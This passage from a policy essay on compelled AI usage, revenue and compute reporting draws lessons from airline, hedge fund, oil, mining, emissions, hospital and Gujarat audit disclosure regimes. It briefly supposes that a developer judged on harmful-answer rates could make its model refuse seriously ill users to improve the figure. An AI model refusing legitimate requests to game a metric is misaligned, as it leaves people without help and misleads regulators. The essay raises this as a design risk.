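The bills' audits have drawn criticism from the accounting profession. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

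Contemporaneous records are those a company makes as events happen. Suppose an auditor asks in December how much compute a developer used for automated research in March. If the company's systems labelled each job by purpose when it ran, the auditor can add up the compute used by the jobs labelled as automated research and test a sample. If they didn't, staff have to reconstruct the answer from memory and partial logs when they already know which answer would be convenient, and even a careful audit can't recover the information that wasn't recorded.

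The FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to the records they reasonably need, and requires companies to keep audit reports and the material behind verifiers' assessments for years. These provisions preserve existing records but don't require developers to label their compute by purpose, so Germer's criticism seems right on this point. The blueprint does better, because it would require companies to keep internal records of their automated research and penalize those that don't.

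The bill protects auditors' independence better than the criticism suggests, but imperfectly. It bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Licensed verifiers would also have less reason to be careful, because they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct.

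The blueprint would send verifiers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. At first, government examiners would do all the checking, in teams modeled on those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, also asked for mandatory, independent audits.

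Government examiners are harder for a developer to influence through fees, but the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. Checking usage, revenue and compute figures is easier than judging whether a model is safe. An ordinary accounting firm with some engineering help could check them, so these checks could begin before a profession of AI verifiers exists.

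## Standard reports from airlines, hedge funds and oil producers

Airlines, hedge fund managers and oil producers in the United States already report operating figures in standard units. The three systems differ in who must report, who can read the figures and how well the units work.

### Airline traffic and capacity

Large US airlines send the Department of Transportation their accounts on Form 41, and their monthly passenger numbers and capacity on a part of the form called Schedule T-100. Airlines must file if they hold a federal certificate and either fly aircraft above a certain size (more than 60 seats, for example) or serve places outside the country, according to eCFR's *Uniform System of Accounts and Reports for Large Certificated Air Carriers*. A privately owned airline files the same schedules as one of the same size listed on a stock exchange, so a similar rule for AI would treat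 OpenAI and Anthropic alike.

Airlines with more revenue report in more detail. Those with less than $20 million in annual revenue report their finances twice a year on short forms, larger ones report quarterly, and those above $1 billion must also break down their costs by function.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled fares and routes, issued this system of accounts in 1972. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later abolished the board, but airlines still file the reports. OMB.report's *Report of Financial and Operation Statistics for Large Certified Air Carriers* lists the government's current uses for the financial data, including antitrust and safety analysis, national economic statistics, treaty negotiations and checks on whether airlines remain fit to operate. The list shows that agencies with very different jobs can use the same standard figures, though not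 how often those figures changed a decision.

The two main units are the revenue passenger-mile, which is one paying passenger flown one mile, and the available seat-mile, which is one seat, occupied or empty, flown one mile. Dividing the first by the second gives the load factor, the share of capacity that passengers used. The table shows an invented airline with two flights.

| | Seats | Passengers | Miles | Available seat-miles | Revenue passenger-miles |
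|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long flight | 150 | 120 | 1,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| Short flight | 50 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | | 160,000 | 130,000 |

The load factor is 130,000 ÷ 160,000, or 81 percent. Dividing passengers by seats would give 85 percent, because that calculation leaves out distance and the emptier plane flew five times as far.

Reporting both use and capacity shows more than either figure alone. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the load factor was 17 percent, down from 83 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Load Factor*. Passenger numbers alone would have shown that far fewer people were flying, but not that airlines were still flying mostly empty planes. AI developers could similarly report the compute they have available and the compute they use. Chip-hours would be a better unit than tokens, because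 the number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the model.

The regulations also cover many ambiguous cases. A passenger flying on loyalty points counts as a paying passenger, but an airline employee flying free does not. Someone who stays on a plane through a stop is counted once in the column for boarding passengers and once per leg in another column. Mileage is the official distance between the airports, so detours don't add to it. Airlines report the raw counts and the department calculates the passenger-miles and seat-miles, so airlines can't choose their own formulas, unlike AI developers, who choose how to calculate their run rates.

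When one airline sells a seat on another's plane, the airline whose crew flies the plane reports the passenger, regardless of which one records the sale. This prevents double counting. The same rule would work for AI. If Amazon runs Claude on its own servers for its own customers, Amazon, rather than Anthropic, would probably have to report that usage.

### Delays and checks in the airline data

Airlines must file their traffic figures within 30 days of each month's end, and most quarterly accounts within about 40 days of the quarter's end. The department takes longer to publish them. It added its first-quarter financial data for 2026 on June 16, eleven weeks after the quarter ended, and its April traffic data on July 10, ten weeks after the month ended, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Recent Releases*. The July update also revised domestic figures going back to October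 2025. Investors in a listed airline usually see its accounts sooner, but they don't get its traffic on every route.

A company officer must certify that the reports match the airline's records, and the department can examine the records behind the traffic figures. Under the eCFR's *General Reporting Provisions*, airlines must also explain any significant change in how they compute their statistics, and normally correct mistakes by refiling the report for the original period. This helps anyone tracking growth, because a correction added to the current month would look like a change in traffic.

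These rules do not require an outside audit. An airline that is audited must send the department a copy of the audit report, and one that is not must file a statement saying so, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Agency Information Collection; Activity Under OMB Review; Submission of Audit Reports-Part 248*. Securities law requires listed airlines to be audited anyway. For the others, the main safeguards are the officer's signature, the department's access to records and the many outsiders who use the data.

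The system's clearest failure is how slowly it changes. Airlines also report a sample of tickets, showing where passengers began and ended their trips and what they paid. The department proposed modernizing its traffic data in *Aviation Data Modernization; Proposed Rules* (2005), under a docket whose number dates from 1998. It did not finish overhauling the ticket survey until *Updates to the Origin--Destination Survey of Airline Passengers* (2023), and airlines began reporting under the new rules with their July 2025 data.

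The new survey covers 40 percent of tickets every month instead of 10 percent every quarter, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Origin Destination Survey of Airline Passenger Traffic* (2024). On a route with 100 passengers a month, it should collect about 120 tickets a quarter, up from about 30. But the change also interrupted publication, and in late July 2026 the department's list of releases showed no ticket data more recent than June 2025.

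Governments should therefore be wary of writing a detailed AI reporting form into regulations that take decades to revise. The basic airline units have lasted because seats and miles hardly change, whereas AI products change every few months.

### Form PF

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had little information about how much hedge funds had borrowed and who had lent to them. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which led to Form PF. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, adopted the form in 2011. Although the form is complicated, the largest fund managers began filing it in 2012, only two years after the law passed.

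Investment advisers registered with the SEC must file Form PF if they manage at least $150 million in private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, according to the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026). The form asks for information such as each fund's size, borrowing and performance. Advisers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds report every quarter and give more detail, including what their funds hold, how quickly they could sell it and which banks they deal with. The reports go to the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators that watches for threats to the financial system.

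The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that supports the council, publishes industry totals from the form in its online Hedge Fund Monitor. Some economists also have access to individual reports. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2021) used them to study March 2020, when the market for US government bonds nearly stopped working. The paper found that hedge funds' total positions in these bonds had doubled in two years to $2.4 trillion, and that the average fund trading them cut its positions by almost 20 percent that month.

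This research was valuable but came too late to help during the crisis. Large hedge fund advisers have 60 days after each quarter to file, so in March 2020 the latest full set of reports described December 2019. In 2023 the SEC began requiring these advisers to report certain emergencies, such as very large losses, within 72 hours. An AI regulator that relied only on quarterly reports would face the same problem.

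Form PF also has gaps in coverage. Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 cost banks more than $10 billion, didn't have to file because it managed one family's money, even though its borrowing was as dangerous to the banks as a hedge fund's. The revenue tests in American AI laws leave a similar gap for developers that sell nothing.

### The fight over Form PF's cost

In February 2024 the two commissions adopted amendments that required more detailed reports. Advisers originally had until March 2025 to comply, but the commissions postponed the deadline four times, to June 2025, October 2025, October 2026 and most recently July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date for Amendments to Form PF* (2026).

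SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said that earlier amendments to Form PF had burdened advisers, "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data" (Orrick, 2026). Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw opposed the delay to October 2026 and accused the commission of postponing the changes "as long as it takes" to undo them (FindKnowDo, *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*). She appears to have been largely right about the intention. In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC proposed cutting back the form, and they justified the latest delay by saying they needed time to consider comments on that proposal (Latham & Watkins, *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for the 2024 Form PF Amendments*, 2026).

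Atkins's claim about the benefit is harder to judge because regulators rarely reveal which decisions they based on Form PF. Outsiders can easily see the cost but little of the value. A confidential AI report would be open to the same criticism. An agency could partly protect itself by publishing a yearly account of how it used the data, such as the number of inquiries it opened, without naming companies.

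The higher thresholds are the strongest part of the 2026 proposal. The proposal would raise the minimum for filing from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the share of SEC-registered advisers that must file would fall from 70 to 40 percent, but the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96 to 94 percent. If these estimates are right, more than two-fifths of current filers report on about 2 percent of the assets.

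Use of AI models is probably at least as concentrated as hedge fund assets, so a rule covering only a few developers could capture most of it. The proposal to remove some of the urgent reports from large hedge fund advisers is less convincing, because these reports partly fix the delay that made the form so little help in March 2020.

### Is a token like a barrel of oil?

Strauss and O'Reilly, who criticized Anthropic's stock-market filing for omitting token figures, based their proposal on the SEC's rules for oil and gas. Those rules are meant to protect investors, so they cover only companies that report to the SEC. Every year, producers must disclose how much they produced in each of the last three years, the average price they received and their average production cost per unit. LegalFix's *Oil and gas production, production prices and production costs* reproduces the text. Companies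 must break the figures down by region and give separate production volumes for any country or field with at least 15 percent of their reserves.

A barrel of oil is always 42 gallons. Oil varies in quality, and its price can halve within months, but a barrel pumped in 2006 contained roughly as much energy as one pumped in 2026. Tokens have no comparable physical basis. Models split text differently, a large model uses far more computation per token than a small one, and some models generate thousands of hidden tokens before giving a short answer. If a developer doubled the length of its model's reasoning, its token count could nearly double even if users asked no more questions.

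AI rules could handle the falling price of tokens the way the oil rules handle changing prices, by requiring companies to report volume and price separately. A token's usefulness also changes, which is harder to account for, so a rise in tokens over five years would be a poor measure of how much more work the models were doing.

Oil companies have a smaller version of this problem because most of them also produce gas, which they measure in cubic feet. To calculate an average cost, they must convert both to a common unit. OTC Markets' *Oil Gas Disclosure* gives two methods, one based on energy content and the other on revenue. Suppose a company produces 10 million barrels of oil, which sells for $70 a barrel, and 60 billion cubic feet of gas, which sells for $3 per thousand cubic feet. Its production costs are $300 million.

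About 6,000 cubic feet of gas contains as much energy as one barrel of oil, so the gas counts as 10 million barrels. The total is 20 million barrels, at a cost of $15 each.

The gas sold for $180 million, as much as 2.6 million barrels of oil would have. Counting it as 2.6 million barrels brings the total to 12.6 million barrels and the cost to about $24 a barrel.

Neither answer is wrong, so a reader needs to know which method the company used. The rules help by requiring companies to report production of each product separately. Developers could likewise report separate token counts for input, visible answers and hidden reasoning, and for large and small models. Readers could then combine the counts to suit their question.

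Regulators could use a standard sample of text to adjust for differences in how models split words into tokens. Suppose a regulator gives two developers the same sample of 1 million characters. The first developer's model splits it into 250,000 tokens, or 4 characters each, and the second's into 200,000, or 5 characters each. If the first reports 1,000 trillion tokens in a quarter and the second reports 900 trillion, the first appears to have processed more text. But the first processed 4,000 trillion characters and the second 4,500 trillion. The conversion would work less well for images and code, which would need their own samples.

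The oil rules also cover internal transfers, a useful feature that Strauss and O'Reilly did not emphasize. A company's average price must include transfers, such as crude oil it sends to its own refinery, at a price like the one an outside buyer would pay. A similar AI rule would count the tokens a developer uses internally as well as those it sells. Google's token count would then include its own use of Gemini, even though that use brings in no outside revenue.

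### Metered figures and estimates

SEC staff read oil companies' filings and send questions about them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil and gas disclosure rules* describes staff asking companies whether their prices included adjustments for transport and quality, and finding one company that had calculated its average sales price wrongly. Production volumes also get an outside check, because states that tax the oil and landowners who receive royalties on it have reason to dispute a low count. Customers who pay an AI developer by the token would object only to a bill that was too high, and nobody would check the developer's own token use.

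The oil industry's biggest reporting failure involved estimates. In 2004 Shell admitted that it had overstated its proved reserves, the oil it could be reasonably certain of extracting, by more than a fifth. It paid the SEC a $120 million penalty. Reserve estimates depend on judgments about geology, prices and future investment, whereas a meter can measure oil already extracted. An AI report should separate past token use and chip-hours, which are more like extracted oil, from forecasts of compute, which are more like reserves.

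The definitions of oil reserves also went out of date. The SEC adopted its main definitions in 1980 and did not start a full overhaul until 2007, judging by the releases cited in the Federal Register (2009). It published the new rules in January 2009, about thirteen months after first asking for comments. One change required companies to use a twelve-month average price, instead of the price on the last day of the year, to decide which reserves were worth extracting. Oil had fallen from above $140 a barrel in July 2008 to about $45 by the end of December, so the old method would have made some fields look worthless because of one day's price.

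Run-rate revenue has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The oil rules are also too slow for AI, because producers file these figures only once a year.

### Public and confidential reporting

Published figures are more accurate because more people check them. Alleman's *How to Find or Calculate Airline Passenger Load Factor* explains how anyone can recalculate a load factor from the T-100 data, and an airline can complain if a rival's numbers look wrong. Missing reports are also easier to notice when the data is public. An airline that stopped filing would disappear from the public tables within months, whereas the 13 advisers the SEC fined $75,000 each in 2018 had failed to file the confidential Form PF over several years.

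Confidential reports can include more sensitive information than public ones. If a hedge fund published its positions, rivals could trade against it, so a public Form PF would have to leave out much of what regulators need. Some AI figures, such as a breakdown of research compute by project, would also be too sensitive to publish.

Published figures are also useful to more people. The department uses Form 41 data for its own public review of each major airline's finances, and researchers, airports and competitors can use them too. Only a few officials can use individual Form PF reports, so the benefit depends heavily on whether those officials have the time and skill to analyze them.

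Governments can set different publication rules for different figures, as the US does for airlines. The Department of Transportation publishes most route data, but it withholds monthly income until the quarterly accounts are due and keeps data on flights between two foreign airports confidential for three years. It also restricts access to international ticket data, because foreign airlines don't provide similar data and publication would put American airlines at a disadvantage. An AI reporting rule that covered only American developers would raise the same concern about Chinese competitors.

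Regulators could also publish only industry totals. This works well for Form PF because the totals combine many advisers, but it would be much harder with a handful of AI developers. The airline rules allow early summaries of restricted data only if they include at least three companies. With two, each company could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Even three would not be enough if some of them also publish their own figures. Suppose a regulator announces that three developers processed 10,000 trillion tokens in a quarter, and two of them have told investors that they processed 4,000 trillion and 3,500 trillion. Anyone can work out that the third processed 2,500 trillion. To keep that developer's token count secret, the regulator would have to withhold the industry total as well.

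## What disclosure mandates have changed in other fields

Airlines, hedge funds and oil producers show that companies can report their activity in standard units. Economists have also studied whether reporting changes how companies behave, mostly where the reports cover accidents, pollution or deaths after surgery.

Most of these studies compare companies that a rule covers with companies it doesn't, before and after the rule took effect. Suppose injuries fall from 100 to 80 a year at the covered companies and from 100 to 90 at the others. Something besides the rule probably reduced injuries by 10 in both groups, so the researchers attribute the remaining drop of 10 at the covered companies to the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

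### Publishing what was already public

American mine operators must report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes safety records online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also required mining companies that report to the SEC to include violations, citations and deaths in their regular financial reports, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). These companies must file a separate notice when they receive an imminent danger order.

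The mine-safety disclosure rule gave investors information that was already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used it to measure the effect of attention alone in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. They compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. The covered group had 151 owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent.

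Mine operators report the injuries at their own mines, so a company worried about its share price might have reported fewer. It has much less control over citations, which government inspectors write. Reported injuries and citations fell by similar amounts, so the mines probably did become safer.

Investors seem to have noticed the new reports. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when the company disclosed a danger order to the SEC as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The typical share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Improving safety reduced productivity by 0.9 percent relative to the mines outside the rule.

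The timing is one reason to doubt that the new reports improved safety. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A listed company owned the mine, so other listed owners may have had extra reason to make their mines safer even without the reports.

A similar test began in 2013, when Britain started requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The European Union's carbon market already published checked figures for individual factories, but to get a company's total, a reader had to work out which factories it owned and add up their emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, did this for 24 companies covered by the British rule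 and 104 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe. Between 2009 and 2018, emissions at the British companies fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

The carbon market measured emissions the same way before and after 2013, so changes in how companies filled in their annual reports can't explain the fall. The study also excluded power stations, because Britain raised the price they paid for carbon in the same year.

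The size of the effect is less certain. A working version of the study, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020), put the reduction at 14 to 18 percent and found that production costs rose by 9 percent. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of about 16 percent, using emissions data that companies had reported voluntarily and estimates by outside firms. The published study's lower figure is safer to use, but it is still a rough estimate because the study included only 24 British companies.

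### Moving the problem out of sight

The British figures leave out some ways of avoiding the rule. They don't cover sites outside Europe, and a factory that shut its own generator and bought electricity instead would look cleaner even if the power company burned the same fuel. The figures also exclude emissions by suppliers and customers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that these average 11.4 times a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys combined.

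An American program gives more direct evidence of avoidance. Since 2011, facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes each facility's figures. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compares covered and exempt plants in a sample of 2,055 power plants from 2004 to 2018. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by about 7 percent at the covered plants relative to the exempt ones. When the researchers estimated emissions from fuel use instead of using the plants' own figures, the drop was about 4 percent.

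At exempt plants whose owners also had covered plants, however, emissions per unit of electricity rose by 25 to 56 percent, depending on the method, compared with plants whose owners had nothing to report. Yang and colleagues found no significant reduction across whole companies and concluded that the companies had moved emissions to plants that didn't have to report.

Some of this shifting probably happened, but it matters less than the percentages suggest. Suppose a company owns a covered plant that emits 1 million tons a year and an exempt one that emits 15,000. If both produce as much electricity as before, a 7 percent cut at the first saves 70,000 tons, while a 56 percent rise at the second adds only 8,400. The company-wide result is also weak evidence, because about 93 percent of the observations came from companies with at least one covered plant, leaving few from other companies for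 comparison. Its margin of error includes a fall of 6 or 7 percent.

Natural gas also became cheaper over these years, and covered plants that burned coal or oil were more likely than exempt ones to switch fuels. The study compared all covered plants with all exempt ones, not just those near the threshold, so large plants might have switched without the program. The fall was larger at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which is consistent with pressure from shareholders. One of the researchers has since called disclosure laws an often overlooked and potentially powerful tool (Muller, 2024, *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*).

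Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same program and found that affected companies reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business, but not their total emissions. Climate change depends on total emissions, just as the public burden of an AI model's mistakes depends on their number as well as their rate.

Publication may have mattered more than reporting to the government. Tomar found in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* that facilities cut emissions after the program published their data, partly because they could compare themselves with similar facilities and partly because they were concerned about future laws. It is uncertain whether measuring emissions and reporting them to the regulator would have been enough without publication. This is a problem for proposals to keep AI reports confidential, because confidentiality would remove the pressure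 from investors and competitors and make the results depend much more on what officials do.

### Were the falls in toxic releases real?

Supporters of disclosure often cite the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories above certain thresholds must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory. Reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by nearly half in about a decade.

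That fall in reported pollution is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule applied across the country at once, so there was no obvious comparison group, and no comparable national figures existed from before the rule. Other environmental laws were also becoming stricter. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so they could report less pollution just by changing their formulas.

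Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). Large reported falls in emissions did not always match the readings. Reports for lead and nitric acid also contained unusual patterns of digits, which suggested that some factories were not reporting accurately.

The thresholds could also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory must report its releases of a solvent if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. One year it uses 10,100 pounds and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 and releases 3,900, but no longer has to report. The public record shows a drop of 4,000 pounds, though releases fell by only 100. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

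Under the greenhouse gas program, a facility can stop reporting only after its annual emissions have stayed below 25,000 tons for five years or below 15,000 tons for three. An AI law could use a similar rule to keep developers from dropping out of the figures as soon as their revenue or compute falls below the threshold.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations at named hospitals in December 1990 and for named surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see things that a database does not record, such as how badly diabetes has damaged the body.

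A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. A hypothetical hospital operates on 800 healthier patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 200 sicker ones, of whom 10 percent die. Of the 1,000 patients, 36 die, a rate of 3.6 percent. If the hospital turns away 100 of the sicker patients, its death rate falls to 2.9 percent, although its surgeons are no better. If 15 of those 100 die without the operation, when 10 would have died with it, deaths among the original 1,000 patients rise from 36 to 41.

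Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behavior in the Medicare records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared the two states with the rest of the country and measured earlier illness mainly by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because a hospital can refuse a planned operation much more easily than an emergency. The table shows how average hospital spending in the year before treatment changed between 1990 and 1994.

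| | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| All other states | +0.1% | +9.4% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey only | −1.6% | +8.6% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but the patients who received bypass surgery in the two reporting states were increasingly those who had been healthier beforehand. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimate that bypass patients' illness before surgery declined by about 4 to 5 percent. In a separate survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

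The report cards also made sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But the number of bypass operations rose only among healthier patients, and treatment began later. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved their surgery later.

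Earlier research on New York had found large improvements, but it counted only people who had the operation. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting only the questions a model answers. A developer judged on its rate of harmful medical answers could make its model refuse seriously ill people, whose questions are the hardest to answer safely. The rate would fall even if some of those people then got worse advice elsewhere. The regulator would need to know how many people asked and how many the model refused.

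### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditing comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high potential to pollute had been required to file a yearly audit based on samples taken on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

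Auditors were probably not taking all the samples, even though an audit firm could lose its license for false reports and could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

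- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, regardless of the results.
- Engineering colleges retested a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the retests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

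The researchers also had the colleges retest some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Retests |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the soot and dust limit, but retests showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have reported readings just low enough to pass.

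Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives explain the improvement better than differences between firms in skill or character.

The plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

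The regulator's behavior probably explains this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in more than 70 percent of cases when readings were over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when they were under one and a half times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Better audits might have changed nothing if the regulator had ignored them completely.

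A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average fall. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say exactly how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Over a longer period, auditors and the people retesting their work might learn to collude. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

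### When a developer picks its own auditor

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires its auditor directly. The FRONTIER Act would keep that arrangement for AI developers, so an auditor would still have a reason to please the company it checks. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but this didn't solve the problem, probably because an auditor known to be lenient could find other clients.

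A large accounting firm would probably behave much better than Gujarat's auditors did, because it has a valuable reputation and investors can sue it. A board that Congress created in 2002 also inspects the audits of listed companies, a little like the retests in Gujarat. But the board does not normally inspect audits of private companies, so it wouldn't inspect OpenAI's until the company lists. Another problem is that there are very few frontier developers. A firm that audited three of them could lose a third of this business by upsetting one.

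Most of the Gujarat system could work for AI. Developers could pay into a central fund that pays the auditors, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed for those who verify safety measures. A regulator could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms that sell nothing else to the developer. The assignments should last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn a complicated company's systems. A second team could recalculate a random sample of the figures, such as the tokens processed on a particular day.

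Tying pay to accuracy suits reports of usage and compute because a second team can count the same things. It would be hard to do this for judgments about whether a model is safe, since there is no agreed measurement to compare them with.

### Why disclosure works in some cases and fails in others

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe how disclosure works: people change their decisions in response to the information, and the organization that disclosed it notices and changes its behavior. They argue that disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions people already make, at the time they make them. Downar and colleagues add that companies may act before anyone responds, because they expect to lose customers or investors over a bad figure.

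Restaurant hygiene grades are a popular example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade where customers could see it before they went in. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that the grades reduced hospital stays for food poisoning by 20 percent. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and that illness fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Even a simple, well-placed disclosure may therefore have less effect than people expect.

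Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure, a very common form of regulation, usually fails. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it. Someone taking out a mortgage receives a stack of documents about an unfamiliar decision and has many other things to read that week. Simpler forms help only a little, because the decision itself is complicated.

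Their argument would be a strong objection to a rule that made ChatGPT show every user a quarterly compute report. It is weaker when the readers are investors, who read company reports for a living, or a regulator with staff for the job. Even so, officials have limited time, and each extra figure makes it easier to miss an important one.

Heart surgeons paid close attention to the published figures and changed what they did, yet patients ended up worse off. Neither account gives this enough weight. Whoever designs a report has to ask how people could most easily improve the figure, and whether doing so would also reduce the harm.

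There is also less evidence on private companies than on listed ones. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), a study of a French rule for organizations with more than 500 employees, noted that very little was known about how to design such rules for private firms. Shareholder pressure probably helped in the mining and power plant cases, but OpenAI has no publicly traded shares for dissatisfied investors to sell.

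### What this means for users, revenue and compute

The evidence supports disclosure when the figure closely tracks the harm, is independently checked, and is read by someone able to act on it. Mine safety disclosures met these conditions well, because investors could sell their shares and government inspectors wrote the citations. The toxic release figures lacked a reliable check. Hospital death rates measured a real harm, but they also depended on which patients the surgeons accepted.

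The successful cases mostly disclosed a harm, such as injuries or pollution, that everyone agreed should be lower. Factories that compared their emissions with their competitors' had a reason to cut them. User counts, revenue and total compute measure the size of a business. A developer with a high user count has nothing to correct, and investors will usually reward it for growing. Publishing compute could even make developers build faster, because one that sees a rival with twice as much may decide to buy more.

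Revenue is the easiest of the three figures to check, because financial auditors already check it, but it has the weakest connection to harm. Investors can act on it and lawmakers can use it to decide which companies to regulate, but neither use gives a developer much reason to make its models safer.

User counts are more useful alongside a count of harms, such as dangerous medical answers, which an outside team could check by sampling. Even without a count of harms, the number of users can bring a developer under stricter rules, as it did for ChatGPT in Europe. Publishing the number would not have this effect unless the law attached duties to it.

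Compute figures come closest to measuring a danger when developers break them down by purpose. A sharp rise in compute used for automated research with little human review could worry a regulator long before anyone was hurt. The figure would be useful mainly to officials who could demand an explanation or order the developer to stop, since the public could do little with it. Electricity and chip records could provide an independent check on what developers report.

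Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether an AI reporting rule had worked. The best studies of disclosure rules for mines and emissions relied on records from before those rules took effect, and few such records exist for AI usage and compute. An AI rule would also cover only a handful of developers, and there are few similar companies to compare them with. Lawmakers could help by requiring each developer's first report to include figures for the previous two years, calculated in the same way.

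## Compelled disclosure in American courts

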